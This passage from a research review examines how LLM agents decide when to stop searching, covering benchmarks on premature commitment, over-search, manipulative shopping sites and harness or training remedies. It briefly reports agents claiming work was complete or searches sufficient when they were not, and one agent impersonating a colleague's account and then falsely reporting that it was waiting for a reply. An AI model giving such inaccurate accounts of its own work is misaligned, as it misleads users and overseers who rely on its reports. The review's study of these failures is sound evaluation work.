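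An agent's own explanation can also show that its answer is weakly supported. In *HybridResearcher*, Yoon, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent from Qwen3.5-4B on questions that require both a database query and a web search. They examined 960 runs on 120 hard questions and used a list of phrases to flag every submission where the agent's last messages mentioned limited time or turns, mentioned the effort already spent, or described the answer as a guess.

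Of the agent's submissions, 72.9% were flagged, including 82.0% of the wrong ones and 48.7% of the right ones. These figures imply that about 18% of flagged answers were right, compared with about 52% of the others. Hard questions could contribute to this gap because they produce both wrong answers and excuses. But when Yoon and colleagues compared runs on the same question, flagged answers were still right 24.3 percentage points less often. The gap was 10 points after they also allowed for run length and whether the key fact had turned up.

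The budget did not force these submissions, since the typical run ended after 41 of 300 turns and none reached the reminder that appears with 10 turns left. The instructions described the number of turns as limited but gave no figure, so the agent could not have known how many remained. It may also have picked up the wording from its training examples, 28.6% of which contained such phrases even though all ended in a correct answer.

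Many submissions rested on admitted uncertainty, which looks like premature commitment, but the figures don't show that the agent stopped too soon. More searching might not have helped. In runs that continued after the first flagged phrase, answers were no more accurate at the end than at that point (the estimated change was −2.0 points, and could be due to chance). If further searches by this agent were worth so little, giving a best guess was a reasonable way to end.

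Early stopping also occurs outside question answering and in newer models. In *DOGBENCH*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) had seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, update software documentation. In 33.1% of 1,267 audited submissions, the agent had missed decisive evidence and filled the gap with plausible assumptions. In 30.1%, the agent edited the first suitable page it found and left other affected pages out of date.

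### Both errors in one system

KARL, a search agent from the software company Databricks, shows how training can change both errors. In *KARL*, Chang, Drozdov and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the open model GLM 4.5 Air on questions about large document collections. To study over-search, they picked 87 questions on which the original model and two trained versions had all found every necessary document.

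The original model averaged 91 searches on these questions and got 53% of them right. The first trained version averaged 52 searches and got 64% right, and the second averaged 32 and got 71% right. Most searches came after the agent already had all the documents, so the original model had been wasting many of its searches. This extra searching was most common in runs that ended in a wrong answer, where the original model made another 134 searches after finding all the documents. In those runs, it probably failed to recognize or understand what it had found.

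The trained agent's decision to stop did not always follow the evidence. In one run, it had the answer at step 7 but made more than ten further searches, some to check the answer and some that only added confidence. In another, it stopped after 13 searches and declined to answer, although the results contained the sports statistics it needed. It had kept looking for a ready-made total instead of calculating it.

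On a question with five conditions, the trained agent committed to an answer after 57 steps in one attempt and after only 7 in another, with one condition unchecked. The original model spent all 200 steps trying to verify everything and never answered. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference between the trained agent's attempts to a flexible policy that stops when further searches add little, but it could also be random variation. Two runs aren't enough to tell which, because the agent saw different results in each and nobody compared its choices after similar evidence.

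Chang and colleagues also sorted whole runs into types and found that training increased the share in which the agent gave up early. They suggest the model may have learned a misleading link between short runs and right answers. Such a link could lead it to stop early even on questions that require more work.

### Does one cause explain both errors?

An agent whose decision to stop depends only weakly on the evidence will search too much on some questions and too little on others. The prompt experiments fit this explanation. Qwen3-8B hardly ever left a dead source, but when allowed to answer from memory, it often left a slow source before it recovered. Reasoning had much the same effect on Qwen3-32B. Neither change led the model to distinguish dead sources from slow ones.

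But the agents did respond to some evidence. With basic instructions, Qwen3-8B was right on 60% of questions when the tool worked and on less than 1% when it failed throughout, because it answered once it found what it needed. The trained agents in SeekBench were also more likely to answer when their latest evidence was good. Most of the agents didn't respond to repeated failure, which explains why they keep using a broken tool, but not why an agent would accept weak evidence as enough.

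The two errors also needed different remedies in Qwen2.5-7B. This model often answered after a single useless result, and the enforced rule could not prevent that because it only ends searches. Stating the budget made the model wait before answering. Success was 33% with the budget statement, 24% with the enforced rule and 37.5% with both. This suggests but does not prove that the faults are separate, since a rule that also blocked answers until the evidence was good might have corrected both.

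An agent may stop at the wrong time because it misread the evidence, even if its stopping rule is sound. Search-R1 called 89% of real results useless, and an agent that does this would search too long even if it followed its judgments perfectly. An agent that mistakes a passing mention for proof would likewise answer too early.

The strongest evidence against a single cause would be an agent that reliably stops when it believes it has enough evidence, reliably leaves sources it considers useless, and still makes both errors. Testing for this requires two comparisons at the same step, one between long and short streaks of useless results and one between runs with and without sufficient evidence. Zhang and colleagues made the first comparison. Shao, Lin and colleagues came close to the second by plotting when agents answered, separately for runs that had and had not reached good evidence. The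 curves were nearly identical for the untrained model and differed only slightly for the trained ones, which suggests that the decision to stop depends only weakly on the evidence in agents built on a 2024 model. Sonnet 5's partial response to failure suggests that this may differ in agents built on newer models.

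## Testing agents on tasks where the deciding evidence comes late

If an agent's decision to stop depends only weakly on what it has found, the agent is most likely to miss the evidence that comes last. Suppose an agent has to buy the cheapest laptop that meets a list of requirements. It finds a suitable one on the first page of results, but there is a cheaper one on page 20. To buy that one, it must reach page 20, recognise that the laptop there is better, give up the one it had in mind, and still have enough budget to place the order.

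Leaving lucky guesses aside, the chance of success is the product of four chances, each calculated for the runs that met the earlier conditions:

P(success) = P(reach) × P(recognise) × P(revise) × P(act)

Most benchmarks report only an agent's final result, which doesn't show how the agent reached it. An agent that ends in one of TreeSearch's traps, for example, may never have explored a good branch, or may have explored one and misjudged it.

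### How stopping limits what an agent reaches

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of stopping after each step. To see evidence that appears at step n, it has to continue after each of the n − 1 steps before it, so

P(reach) = 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

Halving the chance of stopping replaces 0.9 with 0.95.

| Evidence appears at | Reached with a 10% chance of stopping | Reached with a 5% chance | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
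| Step 5 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 1.2 times |
| Step 20 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 2.8 times |
| Step 30 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 4.8 times |

A small change in how readily an agent stops has a larger proportional effect when the evidence comes later. The gain in percentage points peaks at about 26 when the evidence is at step 14, then shrinks because even the more patient agent seldom gets much further.

Improving anything else also helps less if the agent often stops before it reaches the evidence. Suppose the evidence is at step 20, and the agent meets each of the other three conditions 90% of the time and succeeds in about 10% of runs. Meeting those three conditions every time would raise its success rate to 14%, while halving its chance of stopping at each step would raise it to 28%.

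These figures are for an agent with the same chance of stopping at every step and in every run, which is unlikely in practice. If half the runs have a 5% chance of stopping at each step and the other half have a 15% chance, the average at the first step is still 10%, but 12% of runs reach step 30 instead of 5%. Fewer runs reach late steps if an agent becomes much more likely to stop once it has an acceptable answer. If it finds one at step 3 and then has a 50% chance of stopping after each step, it reaches step 20 less than once in 100,000 runs.

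### A better product on a later page

An online shop can produce that second pattern by showing acceptable products first. *CAVEAT*, a September 2026 benchmark by Li, Epperson and colleagues, runs nine simulated marketplaces in two versions each, with the same products, prices and requests. The control version presents products neutrally. The other uses eight common sales techniques, such as sponsored slots, biased rankings, and prices that appear in full only late in the purchase. They promote a randomly chosen set of products that never includes the best one for the user. The techniques change only the presentation, and every fact the agent needs is available before it pays.

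Each request combines requirements, such as a price limit, with preferences, such as the lowest weight. Exactly one product meets every requirement and is best on every preference, so a program can score the purchase without weighing one preference against another.

Across five models from different developers, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of control runs and 17.3% of runs with the sales techniques. The strongest of the five, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. No agent reached the 250-step limit, so none failed because it ran out of steps.

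Most of these tasks had about 70 products. Li, Epperson and colleagues also made five tasks with 2,112 products on 88 pages, where the best product was never on the first page of the default order. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 90% of control runs. In all 50 runs with the sales techniques, it stopped on page 1 and bought a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best.

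The control runs show that the model could find the best product in a catalogue of this size. It didn't need to read 88 pages, because it could filter and sort the results in both versions. The best product came late mainly because an acceptable one appeared first, and the model might have found it with a few more actions. The user had asked for the best product, so the model committed prematurely when it stopped on page 1.

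The agents' own statements were a poor guide to whether they had searched enough. Li, Epperson and colleagues read 200 runs and found that agents often declared their search sufficient in both successful and failed runs.

### Seeing a product and choosing it

Li, Epperson and colleagues tested the effect of position by moving one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results and changing nothing else. The agent visited the product in all 60 runs, up from 45 of 60 before the move, and bought it in 48, up from 0.

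Extra visits can't explain that increase, because the agent visited the product 45 times in its usual place and rejected it every time. Li, Epperson and colleagues conclude that a prominent position changes how an agent treats a product after seeing it. The agent may have taken the position as a sign of quality. Or it may have reached the product earlier, found it acceptable, and stopped before seeing anything better. Counting the runs, out of 48, in which the agent also visited the best product would help separate these explanations.

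Other runs failed even though the agent had found the best product. In 23 of them, it ruled that product out because it misread, forgot or misjudged a fact, most often by confusing the list price with the price it would pay. These 23 runs came from 19 combinations of model, task and marketplace version. In 13 of the 19, the same model succeeded on another attempt, so it was usually capable of handling the fact correctly.

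A test with delayed prices was designed to produce this kind of error. The search results showed the price of a product's basic version, while the price of the version the user needed appeared only on the product's own page. With no other sales technique in use, GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model than Sol, made the wrong purchase in 35 of 60 runs at low reasoning effort. In all 35, it bought the product with the delayed price. To avoid the error, the agent had to realise that the price in the search results wasn't enough to compare the products and open the product's page, since looking through more results would not have helped.

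More reasoning helped on the smaller catalogue. In the general shop with all eight techniques, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 51.7% of runs at low effort and 90.0% at high effort. GPT-5.5 improved from 11.7% at low effort to 50.0% at medium, then levelled off at 48.3% at high. But Sol failed all 50 runs on the large catalogue, even at high effort. More reasoning may have helped the model compare the products it saw without making it look at enough of them.

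These marketplaces always favour the wrong products, so the results don't show how often agents fail in real shops, where the promoted product is sometimes the best one. They do show how strongly the order of the evidence can affect an agent when the facts stay the same. (Li, Epperson and colleagues also built a harness that makes agents check their search before buying, which reduced these failures.)

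### When looking costs money

Stopping early is easier to defend if each look uses resources. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a test by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. They had eight language models choose between coffee products in a simulated shop called Tool-Lab, where the models had to request each piece of information separately. To compare prices per ounce, for example, a model had to request both the price and the package weight.

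Wadi and Ma varied the wording of the goal and the cost of each request. These are the shares of sessions in which the models chose the lowest price per unit of weight, averaged over the eight models:

| Goal | Free requests | $10 per request |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

With the vague goal and the $10 charge, the models often didn't ask for the package weight or for the cents in the price. Splitting dollars from cents is artificial, so Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the price given as a single amount. Models still sometimes didn't ask for the weight.

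The fall from 89% to 29% may be reasonable, since by the value-of-information rule an agent with a vague goal may be right to choose without looking. Few shoppers would pay $10 to learn the weight of a packet of coffee when the better choice might save them a dollar or two. The models bought the information far more often when they had the specific goal, so they were capable of finding the answer at that price.

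The results show that how far an agent looks depends on how clearly the user has stated what matters. They also show that a user may receive a confident recommendation without learning that the agent never checked the weight. The average hides differences between the eight models, so it doesn't show that they all responded to the charge in the same way.

### Research projects that settled early

In research, the deciding evidence is often an experiment that the agent has not yet thought of. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, August 2026) reports case studies in which agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it started with. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8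 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and money for experiments. The original authors then graded each agent's paper.

In pilot runs, the agents committed to an approach too quickly. Kirgis and colleagues therefore required the agent to explore for 48 hours before it started writing its paper, unless a subagent, a separate model instance working for it, rated the exploration as sufficient.

The gate did not solve the problem. The agent on the personas question planned to explore for about 42 hours and test three methods. When a quick test of one method gave some positive results, it dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The agent on the data question considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, although more than 100 hours remained before its original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

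A gate on writing can't guarantee broad exploration, even without an exception, because an agent can settle on a method after five hours and spend the next 43 collecting evidence for it.

The agents also gave up on their most ambitious ideas after small tests that could easily have missed a real effect. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of being sound, a small test detects a sound method 30% of the time, and an unsound method passes 5% of the time. After one failed test, the chance that the method is sound is

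0.5 × 0.7 ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.42

A drop from 50% to 42% is a reason to run a better test, not to abandon the idea.

The agents did receive some of the deciding evidence. On the personas question, the agent gave up its paper's main claim after a fair comparison with a rival method overturned it. Another model instance reviewed the agents' work, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the faults that human experts later found. The agents recognised the evidence against individual results, but they responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and seldom started again with a new approach. The personas agent did try a new method when given an extra day, but that method also failed.

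Both runs ended before spending half the money budgeted for model use. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, the agent had the opposite problem. It spent most of its $3,000 budget moving between hypotheses, and by the time it began a larger test of a promising candidate solution, it had too little money left to test it properly. The budget ran out in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining.

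Two questions are too few to show how often this happens. The instructions also required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had nothing worth publishing, which may have encouraged the negative result on the data question. A fault in the harness for the Opus runs reset one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times, and each time the agent lost part of what it had read. No run forced an agent to keep exploring, so it's unknown whether more exploration would have produced a better paper. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that even several extra weeks would not have helped.

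### The same evidence, early or late

There is much less evidence about how agents revise a tentative answer than about when they stop. Most of it comes from tests that give the model the evidence instead of making it search. The closest test with real search agents used 26 questions and two fairly small open models.

Bayes' rule provides a standard for these tests. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of an answer by a factor, and the order of the factors doesn't change the product. If a model's answer depends on whether the same piece of evidence comes early or late, at least one of its answers is wrong.

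The rule also shows when an agent is right to keep its answer. If an agent gives its tentative answer a probability of 0.9 and a rival 0.1, it should switch only if new evidence is more than nine times as likely under the rival as under the tentative answer. At 0.99 and 0.01, the factor is 99. An agent that was overconfident in its first answer will therefore need unreasonably strong evidence to give it up, even if it applies the rule correctly.

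In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (October 2026), Li, Shi and Li tested what happens when the evidence changes after a model has reasoned about it. They edited a passage so that it supported a different answer, such as another birthplace for the comedian Jimmy Fallon, and had a model reason from one version. They then swapped in the other version and asked for an answer. The model either continued from its old reasoning or received that reasoning in a new request, followed by the current evidence. The questions came from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which both require combining facts.

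| Model | HotpotQA, continued | HotpotQA, new request | MuSiQue, continued | MuSiQue, new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 78.0% | 11.8% | 62.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6% | 74.2% | 9.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 60.1% | 10.7% | 40.7% |

The table gives the share of answers that matched the current evidence. When the models continued from their old reasoning, they usually repeated its conclusion, even though the current passage contradicted it.

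Another of their tests used MuSiQue, which normally mixes the useful paragraphs with many irrelevant ones. The test removed the irrelevant paragraphs either before the model reasoned or after it had reasoned but before it answered. Qwen3-8B answered 35.0% of the questions exactly right with all the paragraphs, 39.5% with the late removal, and 47.0% with the early removal. All six models in this comparison gained more from the early removal.

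The low figures for continued reasoning probably exaggerate the problem for agents. In that set-up, the current evidence came before the old reasoning in the text, and the model had to answer at once. The difference in order explains most of the gap for two of the three models. An agent's harness normally adds each new result at the end, and the model can reason again before it acts. Li, Shi and Li found that models followed the current evidence in most conflicts when they reasoned anew, but not when they were simply told to verify their old reasoning.

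### Search agents that start with a wrong answer

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) comes closest to testing all four conditions. In November 2026 the researchers recorded wrong answers that models gave from memory, then placed each one in a new conversation as the model's earlier guess. The agent could search a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents for up to 20 rounds before the harness asked for an answer. The main agents used two open models, Qwen3.5-35B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B.

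Changing the evidence at different points in the search shows where the agents failed:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| List 20 results per search instead of 5 | The share of answer documents retrieved rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5, which could be due to chance |
| Put the right page at the top of the first list | The agents often left it unopened |
| Put the deciding passage in the agent's instructions | Accuracy was 51.0 points higher for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron than with an unhelpful passage |

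A page can therefore appear in the results without the agent reading the evidence on it. Tests that record only whether the right page appeared would count these runs as having reached the evidence.

Nemotron often failed even when its instructions included the deciding passage. In 19 of 51 runs, it searched until it had used its whole budget and returned no answer. In those runs it searched too much, although the task looks like a test of whether agents commit too early. A larger budget might only have prolonged the search.

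The passage was available from the start of these runs, so it was late only in that it came after a wrong answer. The effect sizes are also uncertain, because there were 25 questions for one model and 26 for the other.

Pagadala and colleagues isolated the effect of the earlier answer in a much larger test that involved no searching. They gave four open models passages that included the correct answer, with and without a wrong claim, on 709 questions in total. A confident earlier statement of the wrong answer lowered Nemotron's accuracy by 16.1 percentage points. When a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 points for gpt-oss-120b.

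The two models sometimes failed in different ways. When the user's insistence kept gpt-oss-120b from giving the right answer, the model declined to answer more often than it repeated the user's claim. An accuracy score would count both as failures to revise, but only repeating the claim would mislead the user.

### Giving up an answer that is still right

An agent that abandoned its answer whenever it found new information would score very well on a test where the first answer is always wrong. A fair test also needs cases where the answer should stay the same.

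*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, November 2026) includes both retractions that should change the model's answer and ones that should not. In the simplest task, the model picks the candidate who has priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody does. In one case, candidate A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority, so the answer is B. The researchers then withdraw the statement about priority, but B is still the right choice because B has the highest score. In other cases, a different candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

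Ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters all answered correctly at first. After the retraction, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. They tended to drop the conclusion along with the reason for it. Writing a brief explanation before answering raised accuracy to 74.5% when the answer should stay the same and left it almost unchanged, at 91.8%, when the answer should change.

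Two collections of logic problems showed the same pattern, but on a task about tracking changes over time, the models did slightly better at keeping their answers. Telling the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of only 3.2 points in cases where they should keep their answers. Agents can therefore fail by dropping correct answers as well as by keeping wrong ones, and making an agent revise more readily could cause it to lose some correct answers.

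These retractions were explicit and came immediately after the first answer. In a long search, an agent must also notice for itself that a new result undermines something it concluded 20 steps earlier.

### Losing track over many steps

Errors can also build up before the deciding evidence arrives. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, a paper at the ICLR conference, studied agents that solve puzzles by asking questions. They measure how far an agent is from the truth as

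Ψ = −log b(s*)

where b(s*) is the probability that the agent gives to the true solution. An agent that is certain of the truth has a Ψ of 0. At a probability of 0.5, Ψ is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6.

Zou and colleagues assume that once Ψ is large enough, a model's errors in using new evidence grow at least in proportion to Ψ. From this and some milder assumptions, they prove that an agent can enter a "belief trap", where further questions no longer bring it closer to the truth on average. Measurements on one puzzle with Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters were consistent with the assumption.

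They then trained models on runs that ended as soon as the agent seemed stuck. In a puzzle about guessing a hidden number, for example, they ended a run when the agent made a guess that earlier feedback had ruled out. This raised accuracy on the puzzle from 61.3% to 91.4% with one training algorithm, and by 2 to 4 points with two others.

If the theory is right, a fact that would have corrected an agent at step 5 may do little at step 30, after the agent has gone far wrong. But better training results don't show this directly, because Zou and colleagues did not vary when the evidence arrived. A direct test would change only the timing or content of the evidence and keep everything before it the same. *The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) sets out such a design, but for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage of text over repeated passes, rather than for search agents.

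### Noticing too late to act

Outside these controlled tests, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined records of 95 complete but failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents. The error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, a message or result contradicted it before the end, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on the contradiction.

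In one run from another collection, an agent needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some software was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Its observations twice contained evidence of the mistake.

The 88% overstates how often agents ignore contradictions in general. Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs, which leaves out runs where the agent noticed its error and recovered. A Claude model did the labelling with access to the whole run, and a contradiction is easier to spot when you know how the run ends.

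An agent may also change its mind after it has done something it can't undo. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) studies an agent that assigns work to other agents and may have chosen the wrong ones. When the agent corrected its choice in response to contradicting evidence before the first action, the resulting risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks. When it corrected its choice after the first action, the risk spread in 56.5% of tasks.

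## Changing when agents stop through instructions, limits and training

A developer whose agent stops at the wrong time can rewrite its instructions, have the harness control when it may answer, or train the model. New instructions take little effort to try. Harness controls require programming and sometimes extra model calls, and training requires example runs, computing time and access to the model's weights. Any of these can make an agent stop earlier or later, but only some help it recognise which questions need more searching. With the others, an agent that stops too early less often will usually search too long more often, and vice versa.

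### Budgets and probabilities in the instructions

In the tests with a broken search tool, stating the budget changed when agents stopped but did not make them base that decision on the evidence. In November 2026, Choi and colleagues found that a stated budget can also make over-search worse. They told agents answering questions about software to expect a budget of 29 tool calls, and showed them after each call how many were left. Qwen3-8B then made 31–44% more calls, and its scores fell slightly. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the model following advice to explore broadly, which was given along with the budget. Ministral 3 8B, another small open model, hardly changed.

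A budget limits how much an agent can explore but doesn't indicate how likely its current answer is to be right. Calibrate-Then-Act, a method that Ding and colleagues published in February 2026, estimates such probabilities separately and adds them to the agent's instructions.

Ding and colleagues first checked whether Qwen3-8B could use these numbers in a puzzle called Pandora's Box. One of three boxes contains a prize worth 1, and the agent knows how likely each box is to contain it. The agent can check a box or end the game by guessing. Each check multiplies the final reward by a discount factor, γ.

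If one box's probability is higher than γ, the agent should guess that box immediately, because after a single check it can't earn more than γ. In one game, the probabilities were 0.04 for box A, 0.68 for B and 0.28 for C, and γ was 0.2.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Guess B immediately | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Check B, then guess | 0.2 × (0.68 + 0.28) | 0.19 |
| Check A, then B if necessary, then guess | 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.2² × 0.96 | 0.05 |

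With its reasoning mode turned off, Qwen3-8B followed the worst of these plans. The prize happened to be in C, so the model earned 0.04, while guessing B would have earned nothing. Guessing B was still the better decision given the information available.

Under Ding and colleagues' rule, the agent checks the most likely box when no probability is higher than γ. This isn't always best. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a γ of 0.5, guessing immediately is worth 0.45, while checking first is worth 0.375.

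Over 100 games, Qwen3-8B matched the researchers' reference strategy 94% of the time when it had the probabilities and could reason before acting. The match rate was 20% with the probabilities but no reasoning, and 23% with reasoning but no probabilities. The 23% result is a weaker test because the model lacked the information it needed to choose well.

### Estimates for real questions and files

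Outside puzzles, the probabilities have to be estimated. For the factual questions described earlier, Ding and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the corrected estimate of its own confidence and the discount for retrieving.

| Agent | Share of questions where it retrieved | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, no estimate | 97.7% | 0.244 |
| Reasoning, no estimate | 61.4% | 0.283 |
| Reasoning and estimate | 65.3% | 0.293 |

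The estimate hardly changed how often the agent retrieved overall, but it made the agent retrieve more when the penalty for retrieving was low and less when it was high. A method can reduce both retrieving too little and retrieving too much in this way. But the reward rose by only 0.01, which could be due to chance.

In a second task, the agent had to write code to load a data file without knowing the file's format. It could test one feature of the format at a time, such as which character separates the columns, or guess the format and run its code. Both actions reduced the reward by amounts that varied between instances. A small model trained on past files used hints in the file names to estimate the probability of each format option. The option it rated most likely was right 67% of the time.

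| Average reward | Without probabilities | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.229 | 0.240 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.259 | 0.268 |

Agents without the probabilities always tested the format before running any code, no matter how small the penalty for running it was. Reinforcement learning raised their reward but did not change this. Agents with the probabilities sometimes ran their code first, and did so less often when the penalty was larger. Among the trained agents, the advantage of having the probabilities was statistically clear only when the penalty for running code was no larger than the penalty for a test.

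The main risk is a confident but wrong estimate. When Ding and colleagues gave the trained agent probabilities that put 95% on a wrong option, its reward fell to 0.203, lower than the untrained agent's reward with no probabilities. With equal probabilities for every option, the trained agent's reward was 0.251. An agent will commit too early if the estimate is too high and search too long if it is too low.

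### Removing the option to finish

The simplest harness control is to stop the agent from ending its own run. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) tried this in *PaperBench* after asking agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch within 12 hours. When they could end their own runs, all the models tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often finished early, claiming that the work was complete or that they had met a problem they couldn't solve.

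The researchers then built a harness called IterativeAgent. It removed the option to finish, and its prompts encouraged the model to work one piece at a time. These are the average scores, as The Decoder, a technology news site, reported them:

| Model | Could finish early | Could not finish early |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 21.0% | 16.1% |

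The two OpenAI models, which had often stopped early, improved, while Claude, which hadn't, did worse. This fits the idea that removing the option to stop early corrects premature commitment but doesn't help an agent that already uses its time. But the prompts changed too, and Starace and colleagues suspect the new ones suited OpenAI's models better. They think Claude might have beaten o1 if they had changed only its ability to finish early.

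Much of o1's improvement may have come from working in smaller pieces rather than from the extra hours. When o1 had 36 hours instead of 12, its score rose by only 1.6 points, to 26.0%. On a subset of four papers, its score mostly levelled off after the first hour.

Removing the option to finish also risks over-search, because the agent has to keep going after it runs out of useful things to do. A 12-hour run of o1 cost about $400 per paper. The agent can also spend all the required time on a single approach, as it can under the 48-hour gate in the research case studies.

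### Scoring the next action

A harness can instead decide at each step whether the agent should continue. Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, built a controller that compares three actions: an ordinary search, a search for a missing link between facts, and answering. It calculates a score for each:

score = max(0, progress + structure − budget penalty) ÷ cost

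Acting in a separate role, the language model estimates progress. Structure combines signs such as a missing link, repeated searches or good support for an answer. The budget penalty lowers the score for searching as the budget runs out. Fixed rules can then override the scores, for example by requiring a minimum number of searches on questions that combine several facts. The controller picks the action with the highest score and inserts an instruction for the model to carry it out.

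The structure term helps a controller that looks only one step ahead. Because the term rewards finding a missing link, the controller can choose the first search in the *Casablanca* example, even though that search doesn't improve the agent's guess.

Fang and colleagues tested the controller on four question sets that require combining facts. With Qwen3-32B and a limit of two tool calls and 300 tokens of output, an average of 44% of answers were exactly right, compared with 33% for the search method the controller was built on. Average time per question fell from 20.9 to 15.2 seconds. The budget penalty discourages long searches and the fixed rules block some early answers, so the controller can reduce both errors.

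The size of the improvement is uncertain. On a score that gives partial credit, these results imply gains of about 15–40% over the original method, but another comparison in the same paper shows gains of 6–18%. Part of the improvement came from a separate step that corrects the form of the final answer. On Qwen3.5-122B, a larger model, results were mixed, and competing methods often did better at higher budgets.

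The controller may also need retuning for new tasks. When Fang and colleagues removed any one of its four main components, accuracy dropped to 32–35%, about the same as without the controller. The hand-set numbers seem to work only together. None of the tests allowed more than three tool calls, so they don't show whether the controller could manage a 50-step search.

### Letting another model end the search

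Choi and colleagues tried a more expensive control. After every step, GPT-6 Luna, a stronger model than the agent, read everything the agent had gathered and judged whether it was enough to answer the question. If it was, the harness prompted the agent to answer.

Using a stronger model to judge when to stop reduced Qwen3-8B's tool calls by 16–17%, but raised the cost of 1,000 questions on one benchmark from $19 to $29 because the stronger model had to read the material at every step. For a version of Qwen3-8B that had learned to search longer, the judge halved tool calls and cut the cost from $38 to $27, but the score also fell from 37.1 to 34.5 out of 50. Because this kind of outside judge can only end searches, it reduces over-search but may stop some agents too soon.

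### Training on pairs that differ in one fact

An agent can learn a poor stopping rule from good examples. For instance, if successful conversations tend to be long, a model trained on them may learn to stop once a conversation is long, whether or not it has the information it needs.

In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) designed their training data to prevent this. In their main test, a simulated doctor questioned a simulated patient, and a model trained from Qwen2.5-3B decided when the doctor had asked enough. After each answer in the training conversations, another model attempted a diagnosis 50 times, which showed how likely a diagnosis at that point was to be right.

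The researchers looked for conversations where the latest question and answer raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points. They cut the conversation there and labelled it "stop". GPT-4o then replaced only the last question, and the researchers kept the new version and labelled it "continue" if its success rate was below 30%. For example, one version might end with the patient mentioning a new medicine that explains a rash, and the other with an answer about family history.

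The two versions have the same number of questions, so the model can't tell from their length which one should stop. Zhang and colleagues used the same idea for measurement, rather than training, when they compared runs at the same step. GPT-4o also wrote an explanation for each decision. The final dataset had 4,780 examples, including extra "continue" examples taken from earlier in the conversations.

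Liu and colleagues plotted the model's decisions in three example conversations. After ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model copied uniformly sampled examples, its probability of stopping rose as the conversation went on, regardless of what was said. After training on the pairs, its probability of stopping rose sharply when the decisive fact appeared.

The original model chose correctly 56.7% of the time in a test on 102 held-out conversations, half of which had the decisive question replaced. Training on the pairs alone raised this to 84.9%, but training on the pairs with explanations raised it only to 66.3%. Liu and colleagues found that the explanations did improve results on complete conversations, but the evidence for the pairs is stronger.

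The full method also did better than asking a fixed number of questions when patients had skin conditions, which were not in its training data. The original model and the one with ordinary fine-tuning both did worse than asking a fixed number. In a separate test on competition mathematics, the method helped a small model solve more problems with less reasoning.

Since every pair teaches the model both when to stop and when to continue, this training can reduce stopping too early as well as too late. But it relies on moments when one fact makes a large difference. Only 51 of the 261 test conversations had such a moment. In the rest, the evidence built up more gradually or never became strong. A separate model chose the questions, so better stopping could not make up for poor ones. A further round of reinforcement learning tended to make the conversations longer.

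### Cutting training runs short

Choi and colleagues' method, JET, addresses only over-search. It uses the forced-answer procedure to find a run's golden step, the earliest point at which answering gives the best result, and removes everything after it. Another model then writes a short rationale that lists the files and functions the agent has examined and states that they are enough to answer the question. The example ends with the best answer forced at that step.

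The decision to stop takes up very little of a long run, so ordinary training has little effect on it. JET therefore gives more weight to the tokens (words or parts of words) just before the answer. Training minimizes

loss = −Σ wₜ log p(xₜ) ÷ Σ wₜ

where p(xₜ) is the probability that the model assigns to the token in position t. The weight wₜ is 5 in the passage containing the rationale and 1 for the rest of the agent's output.

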